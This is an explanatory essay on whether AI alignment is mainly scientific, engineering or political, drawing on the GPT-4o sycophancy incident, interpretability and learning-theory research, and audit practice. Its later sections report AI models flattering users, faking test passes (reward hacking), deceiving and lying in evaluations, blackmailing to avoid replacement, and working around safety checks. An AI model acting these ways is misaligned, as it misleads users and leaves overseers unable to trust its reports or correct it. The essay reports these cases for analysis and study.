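# Is AI alignment mainly a scientific, engineering or political problem?

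## What the question asks

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what a specified person or group intends. In 1960, before the field existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interfere with should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when researchers used it for the problem of controlling future machines far more capable than people. Companies now also use the phrase for everyday work on chatbots.

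People who work on alignment disagree about what kind of problem it is. On the scientific view, the field mainly lacks concepts and theories that predict how AI systems will behave. On the engineering view, people achieve alignment mainly by building, testing and repairing systems to a required standard. On the political view, success depends mainly on coordination, power, and decisions about whose aims count. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about the words "alignment" and "mainly", which people use in different ways.

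### How developers make a language model

Most of the argument now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is a network containing billions of numbers, called weights. Its behaviour comes from training, which sets those weights, rather than from rules that someone wrote down.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers. The result is a base model, which Anthropic compares to an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete in *The persona selection model* (2026). Given the opening of a news story or a forum argument, it produces a plausible continuation.

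Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers therefore shape behaviour only indirectly, through the texts, examples and scores they choose. If they want honest answers, they have to find a score that goes up when answers are honest and not for other reasons.

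### An update that flattered

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave an early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. Together the changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery, so training made answers that won approval more common. OpenAI's own written standard for its models discouraged this behaviour.

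### Three kinds of problem

A problem is scientific when nobody knows why something happens. If a man gets a rash every spring and his doctors have ruled out the usual causes, every new cream is a guess until someone finds the real one. A problem is one of engineering when people understand the principles well enough but still have to build something to a standard, such as a bridge that will carry forty-tonne lorries. It is political when people with different interests must agree or be made to comply. When ten boats overfish a lake, for example, research on fish would do little to help and better nets would make the overfishing worse, because each owner gains by catching more even though they all know the total catch is too big.

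Real cases mix the three, and the GPT-4o update is one. A scientist would point out that OpenAI had no theory to predict what its changes would do in combination. A clearer example followed the launch of GPT-5.1, when the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Months later, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff found that a score meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had been favouring metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the score only to that personality, yet during training the mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the personality. By the time staff understood the cause, the company had already begun training GPT-5.5 on examples that contained many mentions of goblins.

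An engineer would look at the launch procedure. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company has since said it is adding one. The rollback took about a day.

The update also raised the question of who should have made the final decision. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company sided with the users, then decided that this had been a mistake and that its responsibility went beyond what users approved of. Measurement can't settle whether people's approval or somebody else's view of their welfare should govern such a product.

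The engineering account explains this one incident best. The fault was of a recognised kind, a test was missing, and the repair was quick. But it was quick in good part because people could see the fault within days and undo it in one more day.

### Four meanings of "mainly"

Calling alignment "mainly" a scientific, engineering or political problem could mean that this kind of work makes up most of the task, that it is what's most lacking, or that most failures come from it. In baking, for example, flour makes up most of a loaf, but yeast matters more to a baker who has plenty of flour and no yeast, and the oven matters most if most of the ruined loaves are burnt. People can therefore give different answers about alignment without any of them being wrong.

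"Mainly" can mean the largest share of the work. Alignment has so far been mainly technical by that measure. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the literature, found comparatively little work on the normative question of which values a system should follow, and most of that work was abstract. But what researchers have chosen to work on is weak evidence of what the problem requires, since a neglected part may be small or may be hard to publish on.

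"Mainly" can also refer to the binding constraint, the missing thing that would help most if supplied, such as the baker's yeast. Supplying it may take little work, and something else then becomes the binding constraint. Once the baker has yeast, for example, the oven may be too small.

Other people are asking where failure is most likely. They want to know whether investigators would trace a disaster to something nobody understood, a badly built safeguard, or a company that skipped a safeguard it knew how to build. Some are asking which profession should lead, meaning who should set priorities and control the budget. That doesn't have to be the profession that does most of the work. In hospitals, for example, nurses and doctors do most of the work, but managers are often in charge.

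People can agree on every fact about alignment and still answer this question differently, because they take "mainly" to mean different things. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and a friend all believe that testing and repair will take up nine-tenths of the working hours, that nobody can fully trust the tests until someone explains how goals form inside a model, and that if things go badly, it will probably be because a company in a race released its system before that explanation came. Ruth calls alignment an engineering problem because engineering takes up most of the hours. Daniel calls it political because he is thinking about the likely cause of a disaster. Their friend calls it scientific because the missing explanation is the binding constraint.

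Which meaning is most useful depends on the decision. Someone choosing what to fund or work on wants to know the binding constraint. A regulator deciding what to inspect would find it more useful to know which failure is most likely, and a university planning its courses should consider how much of the work is scientific, engineering or political.

### What counts as alignment

Whether alignment is a technical or a political problem depends on what the word means. If it means that a system does what its operator intends, then a dictator's obedient surveillance system is well aligned. The open question under this definition is how to make a machine do what its operator intends, which is a job for scientists and engineers. But if alignment means that AI turns out well for society, the same system is clearly a failure, and the problem is political because making the system more obedient would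 make it worse.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues with good reason that the two senses should be kept apart. If any harmful outcome counts as misalignment, people can explain every failure as misalignment after the event, and nobody can test the explanation. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design beneath today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned, judged by what people knew and intended at the time. If transformers later did grave damage to society, anyone judging by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned decades afterwards.

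The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a careful definition close to the technical end. It concerns superintelligent AI, meaning systems vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task. People have solved the problem, for Carlsmith, when four things are true:

- They have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their makers and users end up dominant.
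- They have access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- They have built superintelligent agents.
- They can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

Access to the benefits is enough for the problem to count as solved, even if nobody uses the system to cure cancer or a totalitarian regime misuses it. It still counts as solved if a less careful rival is about to lose control of its own system.

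Even on a definition that leaves out whose aims the system serves, politics can still decide whether anyone reaches a solution. In Carlsmith's scheme, one acceptable result is to "avoid" the problem by never building superintelligent agents. With several rivals able to build them, that would take an agreement or considerable restraint. The first condition also depends on the competition. Making a system safe takes extra money or time, or makes it less capable, which researchers call the alignment tax. This tax has to be low enough, given what rivals are actually doing, that no loss of control results.

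In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows from economics the model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. Problems can arise with the objective that designers write for the agent, with what the principal can find out about the agent, and with the choice of principals. LaCroix counts the people a system affects as principals, along with those who own or use it. On this view, a system that serves its owner perfectly but harms other people is misaligned. LaCroix concludes that alignment is primarily socio-political, but much of that conclusion follows from defining principals so broadly. A reader who defined alignment by the operator's intentions could accept every example and still treat problems with the choice of principals as matters of justice or law.

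*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out a range of possible targets between these ends, in order, each meant to fix problems with the one before.

| Target | What the system does | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What a person tells it to do | King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can mean harm or be misinformed, and a fast system will meet choices that nobody had formed an intention about |
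| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that hurt them, and those with few prospects learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, well-informed person may still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Theft may be in someone's interest, and one person's interests collide with another's |
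| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that | People disagree about values, and about who has the right to choose them |

Near the top of the table the difficulties are largely technical. Gabriel's example is an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race, although everyone agreed on what the boat should have done. In the bottom row the difficulty is political, because people disagree about what an AI should do. Gabriel argues that the central task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept as fair.

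Gabriel doubts that engineers can first learn to make a system follow any target and leave the choice of target for later. Reinforcement learning maximises a score, so it may suit moral theories that tell people to maximise some good, such as happiness, better than theories built on rights that nobody may trade away. The argument is tentative, and the link between training method and moral theory is probably weaker now than it looked in 2020, because developers have learned to train models against written principles as well as scores from human raters. Still, an early technical choice could narrow a later political one without anyone deciding that it should.

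Defining alignment by what "a specified person or group" intends leaves open who that person or group is. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves this open, listing developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as possibilities. Scientists and engineers can get to work once somebody has chosen whose intentions count. That choice is political, and people who call alignment a technical problem have usually made it already, most often in favor of the developer or the user.

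Jha and colleagues argue that progress under one definition of alignment sometimes conflicts with progress under another. They distinguish three ideals: AI that reliably does the tasks its developers set, AI that does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, and AI that does not take over. A recommendation system that maximises clicks and leaves its users addicted meets the first ideal but not the second. Stopping a model from inventing facts reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, and someone worried about takeover may object to that unless new safeguards come with it. Jha and colleagues concede that some work avoids such conflicts. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both the second and third ideals without much harm to the abilities that matter for the first. Their cases show that conflicts can occur, but they leave the question of how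 often to future experiments.

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, counts six different problems that people call "the alignment problem", and observes that anyone who treats one of them as central is relying on an unstated theory about the other five. Grietzer gives the example of a long-running dispute in which many mainstream researchers call it alignment work when they make models more reliable at their tasks, while researchers who fear an AI takeover dismiss the same work as ordinary product improvement under a safety label. The two camps disagree about whether a more reliable model is easier to keep under control, which is a question about how these systems work rather than how to define alignment.

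## The argument that a science of artificial minds is missing

Whether a more reliable model is also easier to control depends on how models work, and nobody can yet answer the question by looking inside one. People who hold the scientific view regard this gap in knowledge as the main obstacle to alignment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a model without designing its inner parts, so they don't choose its goals directly.
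2. Nobody has a theory that predicts which goals a given course of training will produce.
3. Tests show how a system behaves only in conditions where people would survive a failure.
4. A powerful enough system will sooner or later meet conditions where a failure would be permanent, and confidence about what it will do there has to come from a theory.

Researchers call the first use of a system in such conditions the first critical try.

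### Goals that nobody chose

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares recalls that early AI researchers wanted a working theory of thought but didn't get one, and that most of the field turned to training huge networks on huge amounts of data. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks the prospects for aligning machines smarter than people are dim without a science of how such minds work.

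Soares expects powerful systems to pursue things that were merely correlated with high scores in training, and compares training to natural selection. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people choose food by taste, not by its effect on how many descendants they will have. Those tastes can be oddly specific, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI's score for a "Nerdy" personality led ChatGPT to mention goblins across its answers. The comparison is weak evidence about how far a powerful system would stray, because developers can examine a half-trained model and change its training, while natural selection has no foresight.

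Good performance in training doesn't reveal what a model has learned. One child may have memorised the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve while another has learned to multiply. Both would get full marks on a test of the table, but only the second could work out thirteen times fourteen. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that neural networks present the same difficulty. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but they compute their answers differently and so behave differently on unfamiliar material. They therefore think ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance about systems that millions of people will use in situations nobody foresaw.

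### The first critical try

Soares argues that an AI system able to overpower everyone else would face options it had never really had in testing. In his example, a country thinking of making Bob its dictator lets him run a town first. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still throw him out or beat him up, and he has no army. His conduct as mayor is weak evidence of what he would do once he could order soldiers to surround parliament. Researchers could try to fool an AI system into believing that it had such an opportunity and watch what it did, but they would still need a theory to judge whether the staged situation resembled the real one in the ways that matter.

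Even a very good theory can fail at this point. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, but anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The signs of a flaw were small, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Soares therefore favours making the first critical try as undemanding as possible, because an imperfect theory can be good enough for an easier task, as Newton's laws are for putting a satellite into orbit.

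This example is also a reason not to rely on theory alone. Newton's laws had passed nearly every test within the range people could reach, and nothing in them showed where they would fail. A theory of artificial minds could have the same defect, so people would need a wide margin for error too.

The argument also depends on how suddenly the dangerous conditions arrive. If systems gain power gradually, some will probably misbehave while people can still stop them, and researchers will learn from it. Soares would answer that a small betrayal people can punish is a poor guide to what a system does when nobody can punish it. That answer is more convincing for a system that understands its position well enough to wait than for one whose bad habits show up even when people can correct them, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

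### Why understanding may arrive too late

Soares expects research into how AI systems work to also reveal how to make them more capable. In 2023 he predicted that anyone who saw in detail how a language model worked would find a mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks. Untangling it well enough to aim the system would remove errors and waste, making the system more capable. He guesses that the big gains in capability would come before the big gains in alignment, and that alignment would never catch up.

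Soares draws a political recommendation from a scientific diagnosis. He would rather the world stopped developing such systems than paused to give researchers time, partly because he doubts that regulators could tell a real solution from a false one. Making AI a science again is his second choice, and he thinks it would work only if something prevented the new knowledge from causing a disaster first. Someone can therefore accept that missing knowledge makes alignment hard and still deny that more research is the best thing to fund.

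### A field without agreed foundations

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members don't yet agree on its basic concepts or on what counts as good work. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which the historian Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an achievement that a whole field accepts as a model of which questions to ask and what an answer looks like. In the early eighteenth century, for example, almost every leading electrical researcher had his own theory, and each treated a different effect as the basic one. Benjamin Franklin's work gave them a common starting point, so they could build elaborate equipment for problems they agreed on instead of arguing about foundations in every book.

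In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent researcher, says he had hoped that alignment would go through a similar change but has given up that hope. He compares the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, join the field. Alice tries to extract the information a model holds about what is really happening, even when something has fooled the cameras people rely on. After a few months she realises, correctly, that she is making no progress, and she moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He produces small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After this has happened enough times, most of the people left in the field work on problems where progress is easy.

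Wentworth thinks companies make a similar selection, since a chief executive who wants to keep racing will tend to adopt a safety theory under which racing is acceptable. He also thinks that many newcomers briefly recognize the hard problem, see no way to start on it, and gradually return to an easier one without quite noticing.

The essay explains why a field might neglect hard problems, but it assumes that alignment researchers are doing so. Wentworth concedes that the same process would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. Scientists often make progress by studying what is easiest to study. Geneticists studied fruit flies because the flies breed quickly and fit in a bottle, and what they learned about heredity turned out to apply to people too. Whether work on today's models will carry over in the same way depends on how much those models have in common with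 the systems people fear, which is the point in dispute.

Scientists check a theory against the thing it describes, and engineers build a version, watch it fail and fix it. Nobody can do either with a machine far more capable than people at everything until one exists. Researchers study today's models instead, and then have to argue that these are similar enough for the results to apply. That argument has become easier to make as models have grown more capable and so more similar to such a machine.

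Some researchers borrow from theoretical computer science, where people prove facts about whole classes of problems without working through every case. Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in simple mathematical settings, most goals give a perfect planner reason to keep its options open, which usually includes not being switched off. The proof does not show which goals training would produce.

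Researchers also disagree about what to treat as evidence. Some start from faults in existing systems, such as a feed that recommends harmful posts, and expect worse versions of them. Others imagine a highly capable system and reason about what it would do. The first group sees a self-driving car that misreads an unfamiliar road as a central example of the problem. The second group expects more training data to fix the car, and worries about tasks for which people could not supply the right data even in principle. There is some support for both approaches. Networks have repeatedly shown new kinds of behaviour as developers made them larger, so future systems could have faults that no present system has. But the results of well-chosen experiments on existing systems have held up surprisingly well on later ones.

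### Whether part of the problem is philosophy

Some people go further and say that alignment is partly a philosophical problem, which would mean that experiments could not settle that part. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, accepts a limited form of this claim. Philosophers often ask how a familiar concept, such as knowledge, applies to strange cases. They propose a definition, test it on those cases, and revise either the definition or their first reactions until the two fit. A model must do something similar whenever it meets a situation unlike its training data. To be honest in circumstances that no person has faced, it must extend the concept of honesty in a way people would accept.

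When an AI system extends people's moral beliefs to a new question, there may be no correct answer for it to find. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Several answers may be consistent with everything people already believe about right and wrong, but people still care which one a powerful system adopts. Training a system to reason about such questions might be more like raising a child in a particular culture than teaching arithmetic. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to reason this way, and thinks making sure they do is the harder job.

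He also thinks that others overstate how much philosophy alignment requires. A system doesn't need a refined ethical theory to classify killing people, escaping from its developers' computers or lying about its motives as unwanted. When it is unsure about something less serious, it can often ask. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong, including whether some remark was dishonest, usually without disastrous results. They also don't have to settle the nature of consciousness before they build a safe assistant. They would need far more precision to build a machine they could trust to rule the universe, which Carlsmith thinks they shouldn't be trying to do.

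His main exception is manipulation. Suppose a woman asks a very capable system whether to sell her business. The system can predict that one honest account of the facts will lead her to sell and that another, equally honest, will lead her to keep it. Asking which account she would prefer doesn't solve the problem, because her answer will depend on how the system words the question. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated to explain to anyone. Brainwashing is plainly wrong, but people have no well-developed theory of where persuasion turns into manipulation. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of people by AI could be a catastrophe they can't recover from. Other philosophical questions can perhaps wait until safe systems can help with them, but this one is more urgent because the people working with those systems could already be open to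 manipulation.

The cryptographer Wei Dai has warned for years that AI could be worse at philosophy and long-range strategy than at other things. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai observes that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and that people have no final standard for checking the answers. A system might then surpass people in most areas while its philosophy lagged behind or became distorted, and Dai thinks it would probably be too late to stop by then. People also disagree so much about philosophy that much of it must be wrong, so human practice is an uncertain model for AI.

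The research organisation Forethought is more hopeful. Its *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, so AI could do it fast, and that AI could plausibly imitate whatever gives people philosophical knowledge. Speed doesn't address Dai's worry, because a fast reasoner with nothing to check its answers against may reach the wrong conclusion sooner. The imitation argument is better, but it works only if people can tell good philosophy from bad when they choose the examples for AI to imitate.

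### Reading a network's neurons

Research on the inside of models has moved quickly in 2026. A language model contains units called neurons, each of which produces a number as the model processes text. Early studies suggested that people couldn't understand a network one neuron at a time, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that instead.

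In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's original neurons describe its workings as compactly as the units that autoencoders extract. In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves appeared to have one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons.

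Much of what had looked like a jumble of responses turned out to have developed from earlier ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what a person counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found support for it in work for Anthropic. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron activates for a password-cracking program named John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron has two unrelated jobs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of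 the cases they sampled.

These results count against Soares's prediction of a mess, at least at the level of single neurons. They also complicate his claim that understanding would produce capability first, because in one case work on capability made networks easier to understand. When Cammarata first studied an older image network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. In later versions, 99–100% of them did, because engineers had changed the design to help deep networks learn.

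Someone who understood every neuron in a model would still be a long way from understanding the model, because they would have to work out what the neurons do together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that a model could do without most of its neurons at any given moment. In one test they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to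 286,000 in the largest.

Explanations of this kind can also be illusory. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in AI research, in which popular methods produced plausible explanations of untrained, random networks. Researchers can learn little about a trained network from a method that does this. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific rival hypotheses and stating how uncertain it is.

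Tests of practical use are therefore more convincing than a high percentage of tidy neurons. A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. It also used neurons to examine methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most of those tested appeared only to hide it. Neurons were better than keyword search at spotting harmful text, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples.

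All of this concerns models that already exist. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that early researchers hoped to anticipate safety problems in powerful models nobody had yet built. Good interpretability tools help with that, but researchers would also need to know how training produces what the tools reveal.

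### Predicting what training will produce

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose a mathematical starting point. They draw on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of a network's weights by how well it explains the data. Suppose two kinds of solution compete. One does exactly what the developers intended but is complicated. The other is a shortcut, simpler and slightly less accurate. Let *n* be the number of training examples, *a* the shortcut's extra error per example, and *c* the extra complexity of the intended solution. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the shortcut is

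*c* log *n* − *a n*.

The learner selects the shortcut as long as *n* / log *n* is less than *c* / *a*. If *c* is 5 and *a* is 0.01, for example, it selects the shortcut until there are about 4,200 examples, and the intended solution after that. Developers could therefore describe what they want perfectly in the training data and still get something simpler. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that leaves them out could be much simpler than the values themselves.

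The theorem concerns the idealised learner, but developers train real networks by a different method, adjusting the weights a little at a time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks learned a line-fitting task. The networks moved first towards a simple solution and later settled on a more complicated one, much as the theory would suggest. In this case the simple solution worked on new cases, while the complicated one had memorised old cases, so simplicity isn't always a problem. The formula is a proof of concept, and developers can't yet use it to tell whether a particular chatbot has learned honesty or a shortcut that resembles it.

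Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because the model's own actions determine what data it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that it can make a model suddenly surpass human performance and make its inner workings harder for people to understand. The model may also learn a goal that fits the training tasks but leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, is an attempt to explain part of this process. It presents a framework for studying why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. The framework separates the training pressures that make a trait spread and measures each one, whereas earlier discussion relied on verbal argument. Users' thumbs-up ratings, which pushed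 GPT-4o towards flattery, would be one such pressure. If developers knew which pressures make an unwanted trait more common, they could change those pressures instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models of different sizes. It is the closest thing so far to what supporters of the scientific view want, since researchers can use its measurements to test their arguments about how traits spread. To fill the gap in the argument, though, it would have to predict which traits a much more capable system will acquire, including traits that nobody has thought to measure.

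### Steam engines and gliders

Developers took deep learning from recognising handwritten digits to writing software with very little theory of why it worked. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that this is a serious counterargument to the scientific view, because if trial and error produced the capabilities, it might produce alignment too. They reply that theory becomes necessary when people push a technology far outside its normal conditions. Tinkerers built the first steam engines, but as later builders raised the pressure and temperature, engines exploded and killed people. The British and French governments investigated, and safe operation came to require a better understanding of heat. Nuclear power stations could not run safely at all without deep theory.

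The history of steam supports them only in part. Theory did become necessary, but it grew out of decades of practice, and accidents created much of the pressure to develop it. People who hold the scientific view argue that with AI, the worst accident may leave nobody able to investigate. The comparison with deep learning also leaves out that alignment failures can be harder to detect than capability failures. When a model can't do a task, its developers see a low score and try again, but a model that has learned a shortcut, or has learned to please its grader, may get an excellent score.

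People sometimes cite the Wright brothers as inventors who solved steering before they added an engine, and conclude that AI developers should likewise solve control before capability. A reader replying to Soares's essay objects that this gets the history backwards. The Wrights spent years making gliders fly better, and took their own measurements of lift after finding that many of the published figures were wrong. Once they had a glider good enough to practise on, they worked out how to control it fairly quickly. Researchers who insisted on solving steering first would have had no such glider to practise on. The same reader finds it strange to say that AI became less scientific just when scientists first had working machine intelligence to study.

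The scientific side can reply that a glider meets the same air as an aeroplane, so if its controls work at twenty miles an hour, a builder learns something about how they will work at forty. Work on flight could also continue after a crash, as it did after the Wrights' crashes and after the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a glider accident in 1896. But Bob can tell whether he is mayor of a town or dictator of a country, so his behaviour as mayor may not show how he would behave as dictator.

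Present models are probably somewhere between the two cases. Researchers can study their neurons, shortcuts and response to rewards, and much of what they find may carry over to stronger systems, as findings about lift did. How present models behave with little power is weaker evidence of how stronger systems would behave with a great deal of it. The argument therefore shows convincingly that an important piece of knowledge is missing. Its claim that only a theory could substitute for that knowledge is less convincing, because it depends on there being a critical try unlike everything before it, which nobody has shown.

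### What to do if the argument is right

Someone who accepts the argument should fund research that predicts what a model will be like before anyone trains it, and give less weight to explanations made afterwards. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to learn to read and write the structures inside networks by working out which patterns in the data produce which behaviour. Soares sets a demanding standard, under which people who understood a network could write small programs by hand that did parts of its job, and could predict its strange faults before anyone had observed them.

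The view also affects who should do the work. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, instead of the science and engineering undergraduates who have tended to enter the field through student clubs. He would give them a separate community so that they didn't pick up the existing field's habits. He bases this advice mainly on his experience of who makes progress, and a separate community could just as easily protect bad ideas from criticism. Dai also wants more philosophers, and thinks they would help most by making the philosophical problems clear to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people reasoning through hard cases, particularly about manipulation, and studying how models generalize from them.

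These recommendations take years to produce results, and developers are pressing ahead in the meantime. If Soares is right that understanding improves capability first, funding this science without anything to slow development could bring the first critical try closer. The image network suggests he may be wrong, in which case the same money could buy understanding with little loss of safety. Whether capability or safety improves first is therefore one of the more valuable things for researchers to measure.

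## The argument from testing and repair

People who hold the engineering view think developers can change a model's behaviour before anyone has a theory of how training shapes a model. Developers don't need to know how the behaviour arose, as long as they can see the fault, alter the training and check the result. A mechanic can often stop a rattle by tightening one part after another, and may never learn exactly what caused it.

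### The repair loop

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program that adds up invoices. The program comes with ten automatic tests, each an invoice with a known total. The model can't find the bug, so it makes the program print the ten expected totals. Every test passes, but the program still gets other invoices wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns a high score without doing the job. Its developers would deal with it in a loop:

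1. They observe the fault, in a user's complaint or in records of the model's work.
2. They reproduce it in a test, perhaps by writing a hundred similar tasks, some of them impossible, and counting how often the model fakes a pass.
3. They change the training data or the reward. They might add examples of a model admitting that it can't find the bug, or stop giving points for faked passes.
4. They retest the model on the new tasks and on old ones, in case the change has broken something else.
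5. They release it.
6. They watch what it does with real users, and start again when something new turns up.

A test for flattery might have caught the fault in the GPT-4o update before release, and a company that adds such a test is less likely to release the same fault twice. On the engineering view, alignment comes from many such repairs over successive models.

### What an audit score means

Staff can't write every test by hand, so companies also use automated auditing. One AI model, the auditor, starts from a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace or a system that faces shutdown unless it harms someone, and tries to get a second model to misbehave. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it.

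In April 2026 Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, a long report on a new model. *Section 4a*, part of a set of online notes on the card, reports that an audit of the model covered about 1,150 scenarios in 2,300 sessions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same notes, reports that the judge gave the model about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

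That number is an average of a judge's scores, not a probability of harm. A model would average 1.4 if the judge scored 40% of its sessions a 2 and the rest a 1. It would average almost the same if 4% of its sessions scored a 10 and the rest a 1, which would be far more worrying.

Audits of this size can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses and auditors look at 2,300 uses at random, they will miss it about four times in five. They can improve the odds by choosing difficult scenarios, but then the score doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet the fault. Developers therefore have to keep watching after the tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored.

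### Leike's evidence

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes a detailed case for repair. He had been nervous a year earlier because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which some researchers had predicted would produce agents that pursued their own goals and deceived people about them.

Several models seemed to be heading that way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests. OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations, and its successor, o3, lied a lot. xAI's Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. Most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic removed most of this behavior before release. Leike wrote a worried memo to colleagues, but by his own account, later events did not bear it out.

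Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. In Anthropic's audits, Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the May models, and Opus 4.5 was better still. Older tests and users' impressions showed the same trend, and other companies' models also improved over roughly the same six months.

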